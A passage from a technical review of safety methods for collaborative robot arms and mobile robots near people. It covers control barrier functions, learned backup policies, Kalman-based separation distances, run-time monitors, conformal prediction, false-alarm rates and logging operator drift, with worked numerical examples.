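The shields described so far stop or slow the arm along its planned path. A control barrier function can instead change the command itself, by just enough to keep a chosen quantity from falling below zero. The simplest example is an arm that can move only towards or away from a person, at a speed $u$ that the layer sets directly. If $d$ is the distance between them and they have to stay 0.5 m apart, the barrier function is

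$$h = d-0.5$$

and the arm is safe as long as $h\ge 0$. The layer permits only commands that satisfy

$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h$$

so $h$ may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. The distance shrinks at $u+v_h$, where $v_h$ is the person's speed towards the arm, so the constraint becomes

$$u \le \gamma\,(d-0.5)-v_h$$

With $\gamma=2$ per second and a person standing 1.5 m away, the arm may approach at up to 2 m/s. If the person is walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, the limit drops to 0.4 m/s, and at a distance of 1.3 m the arm has to stop. At shorter distances the limit is negative, so the arm has to back away. The layer leaves the policy's command unchanged if it satisfies the constraint, and otherwise replaces it with the nearest command that does.

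If the layer underestimates the person's speed by $\Delta v$, the distance can fall short by up to $\Delta v/\gamma$. For example, a layer that assumes 1.0 m/s beside someone walking at 1.6 m/s may let the distance shrink to 0.2 m instead of 0.5 m. This bound holds only while the arm can keep backing away, which an arm with a fixed base can't do for long.

A real arm also needs time to brake, so the current distance is not enough. In their method of June 2026, Parma and colleagues therefore use

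$$h=d_{min}-C$$

where $d_{min}$ is the smallest distance they predict during a full stop and $C$ is the 0.25 m allowance from the first worked example. This builds the separation monitoring of ISO 10218 into the controller that moves the arm. Instead of a fixed walking speed, Parma and colleagues use the person's measured velocity and acceleration, which they estimate from camera images.

Measuring acceleration saves space when someone is slowing down. If the person in the worked example is measured slowing at 2 m/s², the distance they are predicted to cover before the arm stops drops from 0.88 m to 0.58 m. But if they then walk on at full speed, the prediction is 0.30 m too short, which is 5 cm more than the allowance. The controller detects the change within milliseconds, but it cannot shorten the stop if the arm is already braking as hard as it can.

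The version that completed 994 laps in the simulation described earlier reached only 63% of the points on its path, so many of those laps would have been useless in production. A second version can leave the path only by a limited amount and slows down when this deviation is not enough. It reached 93% of the points and completed 789 laps, about 19 times as many as under the conventional rule. If its calculation has no solution, it brakes as hard as possible.

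In a test on the real arm, $h$ was sometimes negative while the arm was still moving towards the person. Parma and colleagues explain that $h$ had fallen too fast for the arm to reverse in time, and suggest a larger $C$. They still conclude that the method mathematically guarantees safety. The guarantee holds only if the person moves as predicted and the arm can accelerate as fast as the constraint demands, and at least one of those conditions failed in this test.

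### When the filter gets in the way of the task

A safety layer that changes a robot's commands can prevent collisions and still make the robot worse at its job. *SAGE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this with three robots carrying a load together through gates, corridors and a maze. Because they all hold the load, correcting one robot pulls on the other two. A filter based on control barrier functions changes their commands jointly, by as little as possible.

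| Method in simulation | Success rate | Collision steps per 1,000 steps | Runs with a dropped load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policies without a filter | 67.3% | 127.5 | 16.0% |
| The same method with the filter | 59.3% | 1.9 | 37.4% |
| SAGE, with the filter | 71.0% | 0.5 | 20.8% |

The filter cut collisions by 98.5%, but the robots succeeded less often and dropped the load more than twice as often. A falling load is a hazard to anyone working beside the robot, so a safety layer that reduces collisions can still make other accidents more common.

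It is hard for a policy to learn from such a filter. If the filter limits a robot to 0.4 m/s, the robot moves at that speed whether the policy proposes 0.5 or 1.0 m/s, and a small change to either proposal makes no difference. Training then does not push the policy toward safer proposals, so the policy keeps relying on the correction.

SAGE trains the policies with a softer version of the filter. For a single speed limit $u_{max}$, it turns a proposal $u_p$ above the limit into

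$$\bar u=\frac{u_p+\kappa\,u_{max}}{1+\kappa}$$

With $\kappa=4$, a proposal of 1.0 m/s becomes 0.52 m/s and one of 0.9 m/s becomes 0.50 m/s. Changing the proposal now changes the result slightly, which is enough for training to improve the proposal. The robots still move only as the strict filter permits. SAGE also adjusts how each robot's policy learns so that its learning better matches what would improve the whole team.

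With these changes, the share of proposals that broke a constraint fell from 24.2% to 14.2%. The success rate rose to 71.0%, although the lead over the unfiltered policies is small compared with the variation between runs. The filter still lowered success in the tightest gaps. At one narrow gate, it cut the success rate from 68.7% to 48.1%, and SAGE raised it only to 58.3%.

Li and colleagues' filter uses a model to predict the next step. They claim a guarantee only if the model's error has a known limit, the constraints include that limit as a margin, and the constraints leave at least one permitted action. If one of the carriers is a person, the filter treats that person's measured action as fixed and adjusts only the robots' actions. If the person lets go or changes direction a moment later, the resulting model error must also stay within the limit for the guarantee to hold.

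The team also had two humanoid robots carry objects with a human partner in two formations, with four recorded trials of each. These trials show that the system can run on real machines, but the collision figures come from the simulations, in which all the carriers were robots.

### A backup policy that was itself learned

A stationary arm may still be in someone's way, so stopping is not always the best way to avoid a collision. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues (2024) trained a backup policy only to get out of the way. Before the robot executes an action from the main policy, a background simulation runs that action followed by about two seconds of the backup policy. If the simulation shows a collision, the robot uses the backup policy's action instead.

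This resembles the reachable-set shield, but it checks one predicted future instead of every possible one. Kiemel and colleagues state that for it to prevent all collisions, the background simulation must accurately match reality and the system must keep finding collision-free escapes.

The simulated person moved a hand to a random target without reacting to the robot. The main policy's actions were random, to make the test hard. The table gives the average time until a collision.

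| Protection | Time until a collision |
|---|---|
| None | 3.4 s |
| Braking | 31.9 s |
| Backup policy, the hand's target unknown | 72.3 s |
| Backup policy, the hand's target known | More than 2,000 s |

The last two rows differ only in whether the background simulation used the person's actual target. Without that target, collisions were at least 27 times as frequent. Extending the prediction from two seconds to three did not help, because predictions become less reliable further ahead.

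The backup policy ran about twice as long as braking before a collision, but the test counts a person touching an arm that has already stopped as a collision. Thumm and Althoff would count that contact as safe, so the comparison does not show that evasion prevents more injuries than braking.

The simulation with a two-second horizon also ran almost five times slower than real time. Kiemel and colleagues therefore trained a network that estimates the risk directly and runs fast enough for a real robot. However, the backup policy, the risk network and the tests all used the same kind of simulated person. If real hands move faster, the main policy, the backup policy and the risk estimate may all be wrong at once. Kiemel and colleagues ran the system on a real arm, but only with virtual obstacles that moved as they had in training.

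A learned backup policy can still reduce the number of stops when it runs above a layer with fixed limits. If it is the only protection, no lower layer can correct its errors.

### Predicted motion in the separation distance

The separation formula can also use a prediction that involves no learning. *A Hybrid Architecture for Safe Human–Robot Industrial Tasks* (Lettera, Costa and Callegari, 2025) replaces the fixed walking speed with an estimate from a Kalman filter, a standard method that combines noisy position measurements with a simple model of motion. The formula uses only the part of that speed directed at the robot, so if someone walks away, the required distance shrinks and the robot can speed up again at once.

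In two laboratory demonstrations, the arm slowed and stopped as people approached with hand speeds that reached 1.8 m/s and about 2.0 m/s. At those speeds, the estimate is more cautious than a fixed 1.6 m/s, but it is less cautious for someone standing still. With the settings of the first worked example, the required distance for a stationary person drops from 1.48 m to 0.60 m because the formula assumes that the person will stay where they are.

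Lettera and colleagues partly make up for this by allowing full speed only at twice the required distance, here 1.20 m. Suppose a hand at rest 1.20 m from the robot arm suddenly reaches 0.85 m toward it, about an arm's length. The robot moves another 0.35 m before it stops, so the two just meet, leaving no margin for measurement errors. The worst-case distance of 1.48 m would have left a margin of 28 cm.

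The system measures the distance only to the end of the robot's arm, so the robot's elbow can be closer to the person than the measured distance. It tracks people only by reflective markers on their gloves, so it cannot detect a visitor without registered gloves or an operator while they are completely hidden from the cameras.

### What still depends on the policy

The strongest evidence that a sound safety layer makes the policy's operator model irrelevant to safety comes from early in Thumm and Althoff's training. For the first 5,000 steps, the arm chose its actions at random, without using any operator model, and the shield still prevented every dangerous collision. The arm will be at rest before any contact as long as the sensors locate the person correctly, the person stays within the speed limit, and the arm brakes as planned.

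When someone moves faster than the shield assumes, safety again depends on how the policy behaves. Suppose a hand moves towards the 2022 arm at 3.5 m/s, the speed that earlier measurements suggest a designer should assume for young adults. If the joint is turning at top speed, the hand travels 34 cm further during the stop than the shield allows for. If the joint is turning at a quarter of that speed, it stops in 0.075 s and the hand travels only 11 cm further than allowed. A policy that moves slowly near people therefore reduces the harm when the shield's assumption fails, but a policy that wrongly predicts the operator will be elsewhere may not slow down.

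The safety layer cannot protect a person the sensors miss, because it calculates the reachable set from the person's measured position. The policy usually relies on the same sensors, so it cannot help much either. Pereira and colleagues have the arm stop whenever the system cannot confirm that it has detected everyone nearby. This is safer than continuing as if the cell were empty, but it causes more stops and works only if the system can identify when its detection is uncertain. A limit on contact force offers some protection even when the sensors miss the person.

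By definition, the guarantee does not cover someone who walks into a stopped arm. That person may bruise an elbow, or may be cut if the gripper is holding a sheet of metal at face height. The safety layer determines when the arm stops, but the policy sets the path it stops on. A policy trained with a good model of the operator's routes could keep the arm out of the walkway, while one trained with the wrong routes may leave the arm stopped there.

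A mismatch can also cause more of the unwanted stops that tempt operators to bypass the protection. If someone then switches off the scanner and an accident follows, the original cause is the operator model, even though the safety layer never failed. How much risk this adds is unknown.

The claim is therefore true in the narrow sense that a sound layer prevents contact with a moving arm whatever the policy has learned, provided the layer's assumptions hold. The operator model can still affect injuries, because it influences how often conditions approach the limits of those assumptions and how bad the outcome is when they fail.

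### What worst-case limits cost

The usual objection to worst-case limits is that they waste time. Thumm and colleagues measured this for SARA shield. They recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, inside the robot's workspace. They then simulated how far the arm would have got under different protections, compared with an unprotected arm. The table gives the results for a blunt tool.

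| Protection | Share of the unprotected arm's work |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Always move at 0.25 m/s or less | 38.5% |
| Reachable-set shield without contact | 59.2% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as trapping | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

The people in the recordings worked beside a stationary arm, so they had no reason to react to it. But a real test with a moving arm gave similar results, with 93.7% for SARA shield and 55.9% for the shield without contact.

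Most of the lost time in the table comes from the fixed zone ignoring where the arm is and how quickly it can stop, not from assuming a fast person. Both kinds of shield assume a top speed of 1.6 m/s, yet one completes more than eight times as much work as the fixed zone and the other almost fourteen times as much. In an experiment with real people, Pereira and colleagues also found 36% less stoppage with their verified method than with a fixed zone. An engineer who wants more output should therefore replace the fixed zone before lowering the assumed speed.

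The remaining loss is considerable where contact is unacceptable, for example with a sharp or hot tool. When someone is constantly within reach, a shield that allows no contact reduces the arm's work by about 40%. Using a prediction instead of the worst case would recover some of that work, and the results of Parma and colleagues suggest that the gain could be large.

The argument for still planning around the worst-case movement is that predictions are least reliable when an operator does something unusual, which is when the operator most needs protection. Pereira and colleagues point out that learned predictors estimate the most likely movement, but full safety has to cover every possible one. A fixed speed limit is also much easier to check than a prediction, and it stays valid when the engineer retrains the policy.

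The conventional speeds in these studies are not true worst cases, though. Allowing for a hand moving at 3.9 m/s would nearly double the space that the 2022 shield keeps free at top speed, from 45 cm to 88 cm. For most cells, the better compromise is probably to leave predictions to the policy, where an error mostly causes delay, and to keep a fixed limit in the layer beneath it. The arm can then still stop in time if the operator suddenly steps forward, and it loses little if the operator keeps slowing down as predicted.

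## Monitoring whether the operator still fits the assumptions

A separation monitor measures only the distance between the operator and the arm. It doesn't trigger a stop when someone walks down the corridor at 1.6 m/s, well out of reach, even though a policy trained with a simulated operator walking at 0.7 m/s already has the wrong timing for that person's return. It does trigger a stop when someone walks up to the moving arm at 0.7 m/s, although this matches the simulated operator's behavior. Detecting the faster operator requires a run-time monitor, which checks during operation whether a stated assumption still holds.

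### From assumptions to checks

An engineer first has to state the assumption precisely enough for a computer to test it. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about measured quantities over time. For example, if no simulated operator ever came back within nine seconds of leaving, the assumption is

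$$\text{leaves} \;\Rightarrow\; \Box_{[0,9]}\,(d \ge 1.7)$$

where "leaves" means that the operator passes the 1.7 m mark on the way out, $d$ is the distance to the arm in metres, and the box means "at every moment of the next nine seconds". Each formula also has a robustness value, here the smallest value of $d - 1.7$ in that time. An operator who turns round at 1.9 m leaves a robustness of 0.2 m. One who comes back to 1.2 m gives −0.5 m, which is a violation.

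The table shows checks for a policy trained with operators walking at 0.5 to 1.8 m/s.

| Assumption | Check in the cell | When a departure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Speed within the trained range | Compare measured speed with the limits; apply the lower one only between work areas | Within a fraction of a second |
| Known route | Measure the distance to the nearest trained route | Once the operator is further off the route than the sensor error |
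| Expected task order | Compare each new task with the list of permitted next tasks | When the operator's destination becomes clear, often after several seconds |
| One person present | Count the people in the cell | As soon as the sensors can tell two people apart |

The last check, on the number of people in the cell, is easy to forget because the perception system may itself assume that number. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) assumes that exactly one person is present throughout, and leaves people entering and leaving to future work. A cell that uses such a system needs a separate way to count people, such as a scanner at the entrance.

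Explicit checks miss assumptions that nobody wrote down, so Thumm, Frei and colleagues' system also tests whether its inputs resemble the training data. It estimates a person's posture from two cameras, predicts the next movements, and passes the predicted regions to SARA shield. If an image or a sequence of postures is too unusual, the system rejects it and uses the posture it predicted earlier. This reduced interruptions by 24% in real operation. But if the earlier prediction was wrong, the substitute posture is wrong too, and unusual movement is a likely cause of such errors.

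### How long detection takes

Speed is the simplest assumption to check, yet even this check takes time. If two positions are measured $\Delta t$ apart, each with a standard error of 0.03 m, the calculated speed has an error of

$$\sigma_v = \frac{\sqrt{2}\cdot 0.03}{\Delta t}$$

At 0.2 s, this is about 0.21 m/s. The difference between 0.7 and 1.6 m/s is more than four times as large, so the two speeds are clearly distinguishable. In that time, an operator walking at 1.6 m/s has moved 0.32 m.

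The monitor repeats this comparison all day, so one clear result is not enough. The next table assumes independent, normally distributed errors and an alarm threshold of 1.15 m/s, halfway between the two speeds.

| Time between positions | Speed error | Distance walked at 1.6 m/s | False alarms beside someone walking at 0.7 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.42 m/s | 0.16 m | More than one a second |
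| 0.2 s | 0.21 m/s | 0.32 m | One every 12 seconds |
| 0.3 s | 0.14 m/s | 0.48 m | One every 7 minutes |
| 0.4 s | 0.11 m/s | 0.64 m | One every 10 hours |

If the arm brakes only after the alarm, this delay belongs in the separation formula. With $T_m$ for the time the monitor needs,

$$S_p = v_h\,(T_m + T_r + T_s) + v_r\,(T_m + T_r) + \frac{v_r^2}{2a_s} + C$$

The arm also keeps moving during the delay, so the required distance grows by $(v_h + v_r)\,T_m$. With the settings of the first worked example, it rises from 1.48 m to 2.00 m for a delay of 0.2 s, and to 2.52 m for 0.4 s.

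A separation monitor that always assumes 1.6 m/s does not depend on the alarm, so it avoids this problem. The danger arises when an engineer uses the speed check to justify a shorter distance for slow operators. For an operator moving at 0.7 m/s, the original formula requires only 0.99 m. Suppose an operator standing 1.5 m away suddenly walks toward the arm at 1.6 m/s. After 0.2 s, the gap is 0.98 m, already below that limit, so the alarm comes no earlier than the ordinary stop would have. The operator reaches the arm while it is still moving at about 0.35 m/s. Even with perfect sensors, the operator would have to start at least 1.75 m away for the arm to stop before contact.

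Slow computation has the same effect as slow measurement. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* that if a person walking at 1.42 m/s and a robot moving at 1.0 m/s approach each other, the gap between them shrinks by 0.24 m during a prediction that takes 0.1 s.

A scheduler has far more time to respond. If the monitor detects a fast operator at the start of the 14.4 m trip in Marzi's cell, nearly nine seconds remain before the operator is back at the bench. But the policy there cannot interrupt a task, so the alarm has to act on the arm directly.

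### Confidence in the model of the person

A speed limit gives a yes or a no. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, calculate instead how well a model explains the person's recent movement, and widen the predictions when it explains it badly. Their model gives each action $u$ in situation $x$ a value $Q$, which is higher the more directly the action leads to the person's goal. The probability of an action is then

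$$P(u \mid x;\beta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x,u')}}$$

When $\beta$ is large, the person almost always takes the most direct route, and when it is near zero, all actions are about equally likely. Researchers traditionally call $\beta$ the person's rationality, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as confidence in the model, because someone who walks around a coffee spill seems irrational only if the spill is missing from the model.

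After each observed action, the system updates the probability $b(\beta)$ of each possible confidence value by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(\beta) = \frac{P(u_t \mid x_t;\beta)\,b_t(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'} P(u_t \mid x_t;\beta')\,b_t(\beta')}$$

A simplified example shows how strongly the system's confidence reacts to a single step. The operator is 5 m from the bench and can step 1 m forwards, left, right or back, and $\beta$ is either 10 or 0.05. The probability of a step to the left is 0.0017% with $\beta = 10$ and 25% with $\beta = 0.05$. If the system starts out 99% sure of the high value, one step to the left reduces this to 0.7%. The predicted probability of a forward step drops from 99% to 27%, so the region the robot has to avoid spreads in every direction. Confidence recovers more slowly, and after four forward steps the probability of the high value is back to only about 58%. Shorter steps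 each provide less evidence, so they change the confidence more gradually.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them beside a simulated four-rotor drone. They compared adaptive confidence with fixed confidence values of 10 and 0.05. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three performed similarly. When people avoided a coffee spill missing from the model, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance and reached its destination sooner, while both fixed settings let the drone come closer to people. When people walked to a destination missing from the model, the distances were similar, but the adaptive drone was several seconds faster.

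The drone's planner rejects paths with a collision probability above 1%, but it rates each path by its riskiest moment. A path with twenty moments at 1% each could have a total collision probability of almost 20% and still pass. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic and rely on constant replanning to correct it, but a scheduler committed to a 20 s task cannot replan during the task.

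Confidence can also stay high when a person gradually speeds up, because the drone's model adjusts its predictions using a running average of their walking speed. A cobot would therefore still need the separate speed check. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019) shows a case in which a Bayesian predictor relies too heavily on its model and assigns too little probability to a person's likely positions. The paper's alternative uses the model only to separate likely from unlikely actions, then covers every position the person could reach through the likely ones.

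When several people are present, each needs a separate confidence value, as in *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (2018). Lu and colleagues made this fast enough for crowded rooms by simulating 8,192 possible futures per person in parallel on a graphics processor. Their system made 125 predictions a second for one person and 11 for five people, though the five-person test also had more possible goals and a live display.

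In Lu and colleagues' 9.6 by 5.4 m room, the predicted regions filled most of the free space and the robot became too cautious. They solved this by treating fast movement as almost impossible for anyone the camera detected as stationary. This frees space but brings back the assumption that a person standing still will not suddenly start moving, and a sudden start is what made the alarm late in the example above. They observed near misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and mismatch between model and person, but they do not report how many.

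### Regions that adapt to past errors

Conformal prediction uses the errors of earlier predictions to estimate how far off the next one may be, without a model of why people move. Given 99 recorded errors, an engineer who accepts a 10% miss rate draws a circle around the next predicted position, with the 90th smallest error as its radius. The person will be inside the circle with at least 90% probability if the new case is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases was equally likely. A new operator who walks faster than those recorded breaks this condition.

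Thumm, Frei and colleagues use this fixed form at a far stricter rate. Their regions are 7.6 times smaller by volume than regions based on a standard speed limit. They bound the probability of a dangerous failure at 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, just under the limit of 10⁻⁶ that cobot applications commonly have to meet, and note that this is necessary but not sufficient for certification.

However, the person in the test distribution spends only 2.3 minutes per hour in the robot's workspace. If risk grows in proportion to that time, the bound exceeds the limit beyond about 2.4 minutes per hour and reaches about twelve times the limit for an operator who spends half of each hour beside the arm. Time in the workspace is therefore another assumption to monitor.

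Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the regions change with the errors. After each prediction, the method updates its setting by

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

where $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\gamma$ is the step size, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the truth fell outside the last region and 0 otherwise. A smaller $\alpha_t$ produces a larger region. With a target of 10% and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

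If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the region becomes infinite and cannot miss. If it rises above 1, the region is empty and cannot hit. The setting therefore never strays more than one step outside the range from 0 to 1, and adding up all the updates gives

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

This bound holds whatever people do, but it covers only the average over $T$ predictions. With the same numbers and a starting value of 0.1, the right-hand side is $181/T$. At ten predictions a second, it takes about 30 minutes to guarantee an average miss rate within one percentage point of the target.

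In the worst case, the region becomes infinite only after 23 misses in a row. That takes 2.3 s, in which someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.7 m, so the operator may need protection much sooner. The region would usually grow enough to contain the operator before then, and a larger step size would shorten the delay. But Gibbs and Candès warn that large steps make the regions swing between too large and too small. Their tests included stock market volatility, where a few days of poor regions cause no physical injury.

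Even when the average miss rate is on target, the misses can cluster when the operator is near the arm. An hour contains 36,000 predictions, so a 10% miss rate allows 3,600 misses, or six minutes' worth. If the operator is near the arm for only 2.3 minutes of that hour, every predicted region during those minutes could be wrong and the method would still meet its target.

Later variants reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods if the errors are distributed smoothly enough. The crowd robot of Yao and colleagues uses this variant. It runs several step sizes in parallel for each pedestrian and favours those that have recently worked best. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) adapts more quickly, but its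 coverage guarantee still applies only in the long run.

### A recent test in crowds

*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) addresses another weakness, that very large regions can leave a robot with no permitted path. It keeps a separate radius for each of 12 future time steps and adjusts each radius using the latest error and the accumulated errors. A planner can propose a path that enters the regions, with a penalty for doing so, and a separate check accepts or rejects the path. If the path is rejected, the robot tests prepared manoeuvres for holding position, slowing and braking. If none passes, it brakes anyway and records that it had no verified action.

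The simulations had 4, 8 or 12 pedestrians in a 10 m square, with three patterns of movement and ten runs per setting. With the proposed method, the robot reached its goal in at least 80% of the runs in every setting and collided in at most 10%. A planner with ordinary adaptive conformal regions also rarely collided, but against an opposing flow of eight people it took 102 s, compared with 39 s for the proposed method, and never arrived within the time limit. Its regions repeatedly grew to infinity when the pedestrians' behaviour shifted.

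With only ten runs, even a setting with no collisions is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26%. In a separate comparison with eight pedestrians, Guo and colleagues' method reached the goal in every run but collided in 20% of them, so a "successful" run can include a collision.

Their guarantee limits the share of moments with too little clearance to the sum of three terms: the chosen miss rate, a term that shrinks over time, and the share of moments when the sensors missed someone or no verified action existed. A cell could not log the people its sensors missed, but it could log the moments without a verified action, and an increase in those could serve as an early warning.

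### Monitors learned as Markov models

Whether a movement is unusual is a different question from whether it is dangerous. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) estimates the danger directly, as the probability of a safety violation within a set number of steps. It uses a hidden Markov model, in which the true situation moves between states with certain probabilities and the monitor receives only imperfect observations. In a cobot cell, the hidden state could include whether the operator is on the way to the store or about to turn back.

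Rare events make these probabilities hard to learn, so Skurka and colleagues store each one as an interval. If a state occurs $N$ times and a certain transition follows it $k$ times, both ends of the interval $[p_l, p_u]$ move towards the observed frequency:

$$p_l \leftarrow \frac{n\,p_l + k}{n+N},\qquad p_u \leftarrow \frac{n\,p_u + k}{n+N}$$

Here $n$ is the weight of earlier evidence. If the interval starts at 1% to 99% with a weight of 10, three returns in 100 departures from the bench narrow it to 2.8% to 11.7%. When new data fall outside the old interval, the method gives the earlier evidence less weight, so the interval adjusts faster.

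The monitor then calculates the highest risk that the probability intervals allow. If turning back leads to contact in 20% of cases, the observed frequency of 3% gives a risk of 0.6%, while the upper end of the interval gives 2.3%. With an alarm threshold of 1%, only the upper-end estimate triggers the alarm.

Skurka and colleagues tested their monitors on models of an aircraft landing near ground vehicles, two robots evading each other, and the game of snakes and ladders. In one version of the robot model, a monitor with single probabilities underestimated the risk in almost half of the sequences, while the interval monitor almost never did. However, the interval monitor underestimated some risks in snakes and ladders when the researchers left out part of the state. No method came close to the ideal risk estimate in the largest aircraft models, one of which did not finish within 12 hours.

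In one robot model, the interval monitor took 20 ms per estimate, about eleven times as long as the version with single probabilities. An operator walking at 1.6 m/s moves about 3 cm in that time, which is acceptable in most cells.

None of these tests involved people, and the method learns from simulation runs. If those runs use the same simulated operator as the policy's training, the monitor will repeat the policy's mistakes. If that operator never turned back, the interval will be narrow and near zero, and the monitor will calculate a low risk just when the real operator turns back. To avoid this, the runs have to come from the real cell, or at least from a deliberately different operator model.

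### Slowing, switching and stopping

An alarm helps only if the robot responds appropriately. Slowing the arm is the mildest response and suits a fast operator who is still some distance away. Slowed to 0.25 m/s, the arm in the worked example needs 0.70 m of separation instead of 1.48 m, so the operator can come closer before the arm has to stop.

If the operator changes the task order or takes an unfamiliar route, the policy's choice of tasks is a bigger problem than the arm's speed. The cell can then switch to a simpler controller, such as a fixed rule that lets the arm work only at the end of the table away from the operator. This rule will probably be slower than the policy, but it depends on the operator's position rather than a prediction of what they will do next.

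A full stop is justified when a second person appears or the camera loses track of someone, because the system may no longer have a reliable position for everyone. But stopping can also be harmful. In the pallet cell, the robot could stop with a load in the operator's way. When there is time, it is better for the robot to put the part down or move its arm out of the walkway before stopping, under a safety layer that does not rely on the failed assumption.

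The system needs separate conditions for resuming, or the robot will switch back and forth whenever the operator is close to a limit. Thumm, Frei and colleagues' system accepts a new prediction only after a set number of consecutive postures have come from real images. A cell that monitors walking speed could raise the alarm above 1.8 m/s and return to the learned policy only after ten seconds below 1.5 m/s. After a full stop, the system should also confirm that it has located everyone, and someone outside the protected space should restart the arm.

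After a stop, the arm may also be halfway through a task with a part in its gripper, a state that never occurs at a decision point in Marzi's simulator. The simpler controller should finish or undo that task before the policy takes over again.

### False alarms and base rates

Most alarms can be false even when the monitor is fairly accurate. If a share $p$ of trips contains a real departure from the assumptions, and the monitor detects a share $s$ of these departures but also raises an alarm on a share $f$ of ordinary trips, the probability that an alarm is real is

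$$P(\text{departure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

The table assumes that the monitor detects 95% of departures.

| Trips with a real departure | Real alarms if 5% of ordinary trips trigger one | Real alarms if 0.5% do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 66% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 16% |

Limiting false alarms to even 5% of trips is demanding. A monitor that makes ten independent checks a second makes 200 during a 20 s trip, so each check can have at most about a 1 in 3,900 chance of raising a false alarm.

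The disruption from false alarms depends on how the robot responds to them. If departures occur on 1% of trips and the monitor gives false alarms on 5% of the others, it raises about 59 alarms per 1,000 trips. Stopping the robot for 20 s at each alarm would lose about 20 minutes in total, while slowing it enough to lose 3 s each time would lose about 3 minutes. It therefore makes sense to slow the arm on weak evidence and require stronger evidence for a stop, as long as the separation monitor can still stop the arm independently.

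### Slow drift over weeks

Some changes are too gradual to trigger an alarm. For example, operators may become slightly faster every week as they get used to the robot, without any single trip looking unusual. Adaptive methods can hide this drift because they enlarge their regions as the errors grow, which keeps the miss rate at its intended level. An engineer therefore has to record the size of the regions as well as the misses.

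A useful log contains the duration and top speed of each trip, protective stops, the time people spend in the workspace, and near misses. A near miss needs a numerical definition, such as a gap of less than 0.25 m while the arm is moving. The robustness values described earlier are also worth keeping because they measure how close operators come to breaking an assumption. Names are unnecessary, and leaving them out makes it harder to misuse the log to rate workers. Without names, however, the engineer cannot tell whether trips became faster because people gained experience or because a new colleague started.

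Weekly averages can reveal small changes. If the trip to the store and back varies by about 3 s and operators make it 300 times a week, the weekly average is accurate to about 0.17 s. A half-second change would be visible within a week, and at 0.7 m/s a change of that size is enough to bring the operator back before a gripper change ends.

Halts are rarer, so they are less informative. Marzi's policy caused 0.5 halts per order, which would be about 45 in a 40-hour week. If halts occur independently, chance alone would rarely produce more than 65 in a week. The engineer would therefore notice a rise to 0.75 per order within a week or two, but could easily miss a rise to 0.55.

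The engineer should decide in advance what will trigger retraining, because each bad week is easy to explain away. One possible rule allows at most 1% of trips to leave the trained speed range. With 300 trips a week, a true rate of 1% produces three such trips on average and eight or more only about once in 84 weeks, so eight in a week is a reasonable trigger. A single near miss of a kind that never occurred in training should also trigger retraining.

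If the log shows people approaching faster than the speed set in the separation monitor, the engineer has to immediately raise that setting or slow the arm, because retraining the policy would not restore the monitor's protection. If only the policy's assumptions are wrong, the cell can run on the simpler controller while the engineer adds the logged behaviour to the simulator and retrains the policy.

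The new policy then needs the full set of tests again, including the speed sweep, because retraining can change its behaviour around operators it handled well before. The engineer should keep some of the logged trips out of training for use in these tests. The new policy can also run alongside the old controller for a few shifts, choosing actions without moving the arm, to show where the two disagree. This would not show how operators respond to the new policy, so the weekly comparison has to start again with a new baseline once the policy controls the arm.
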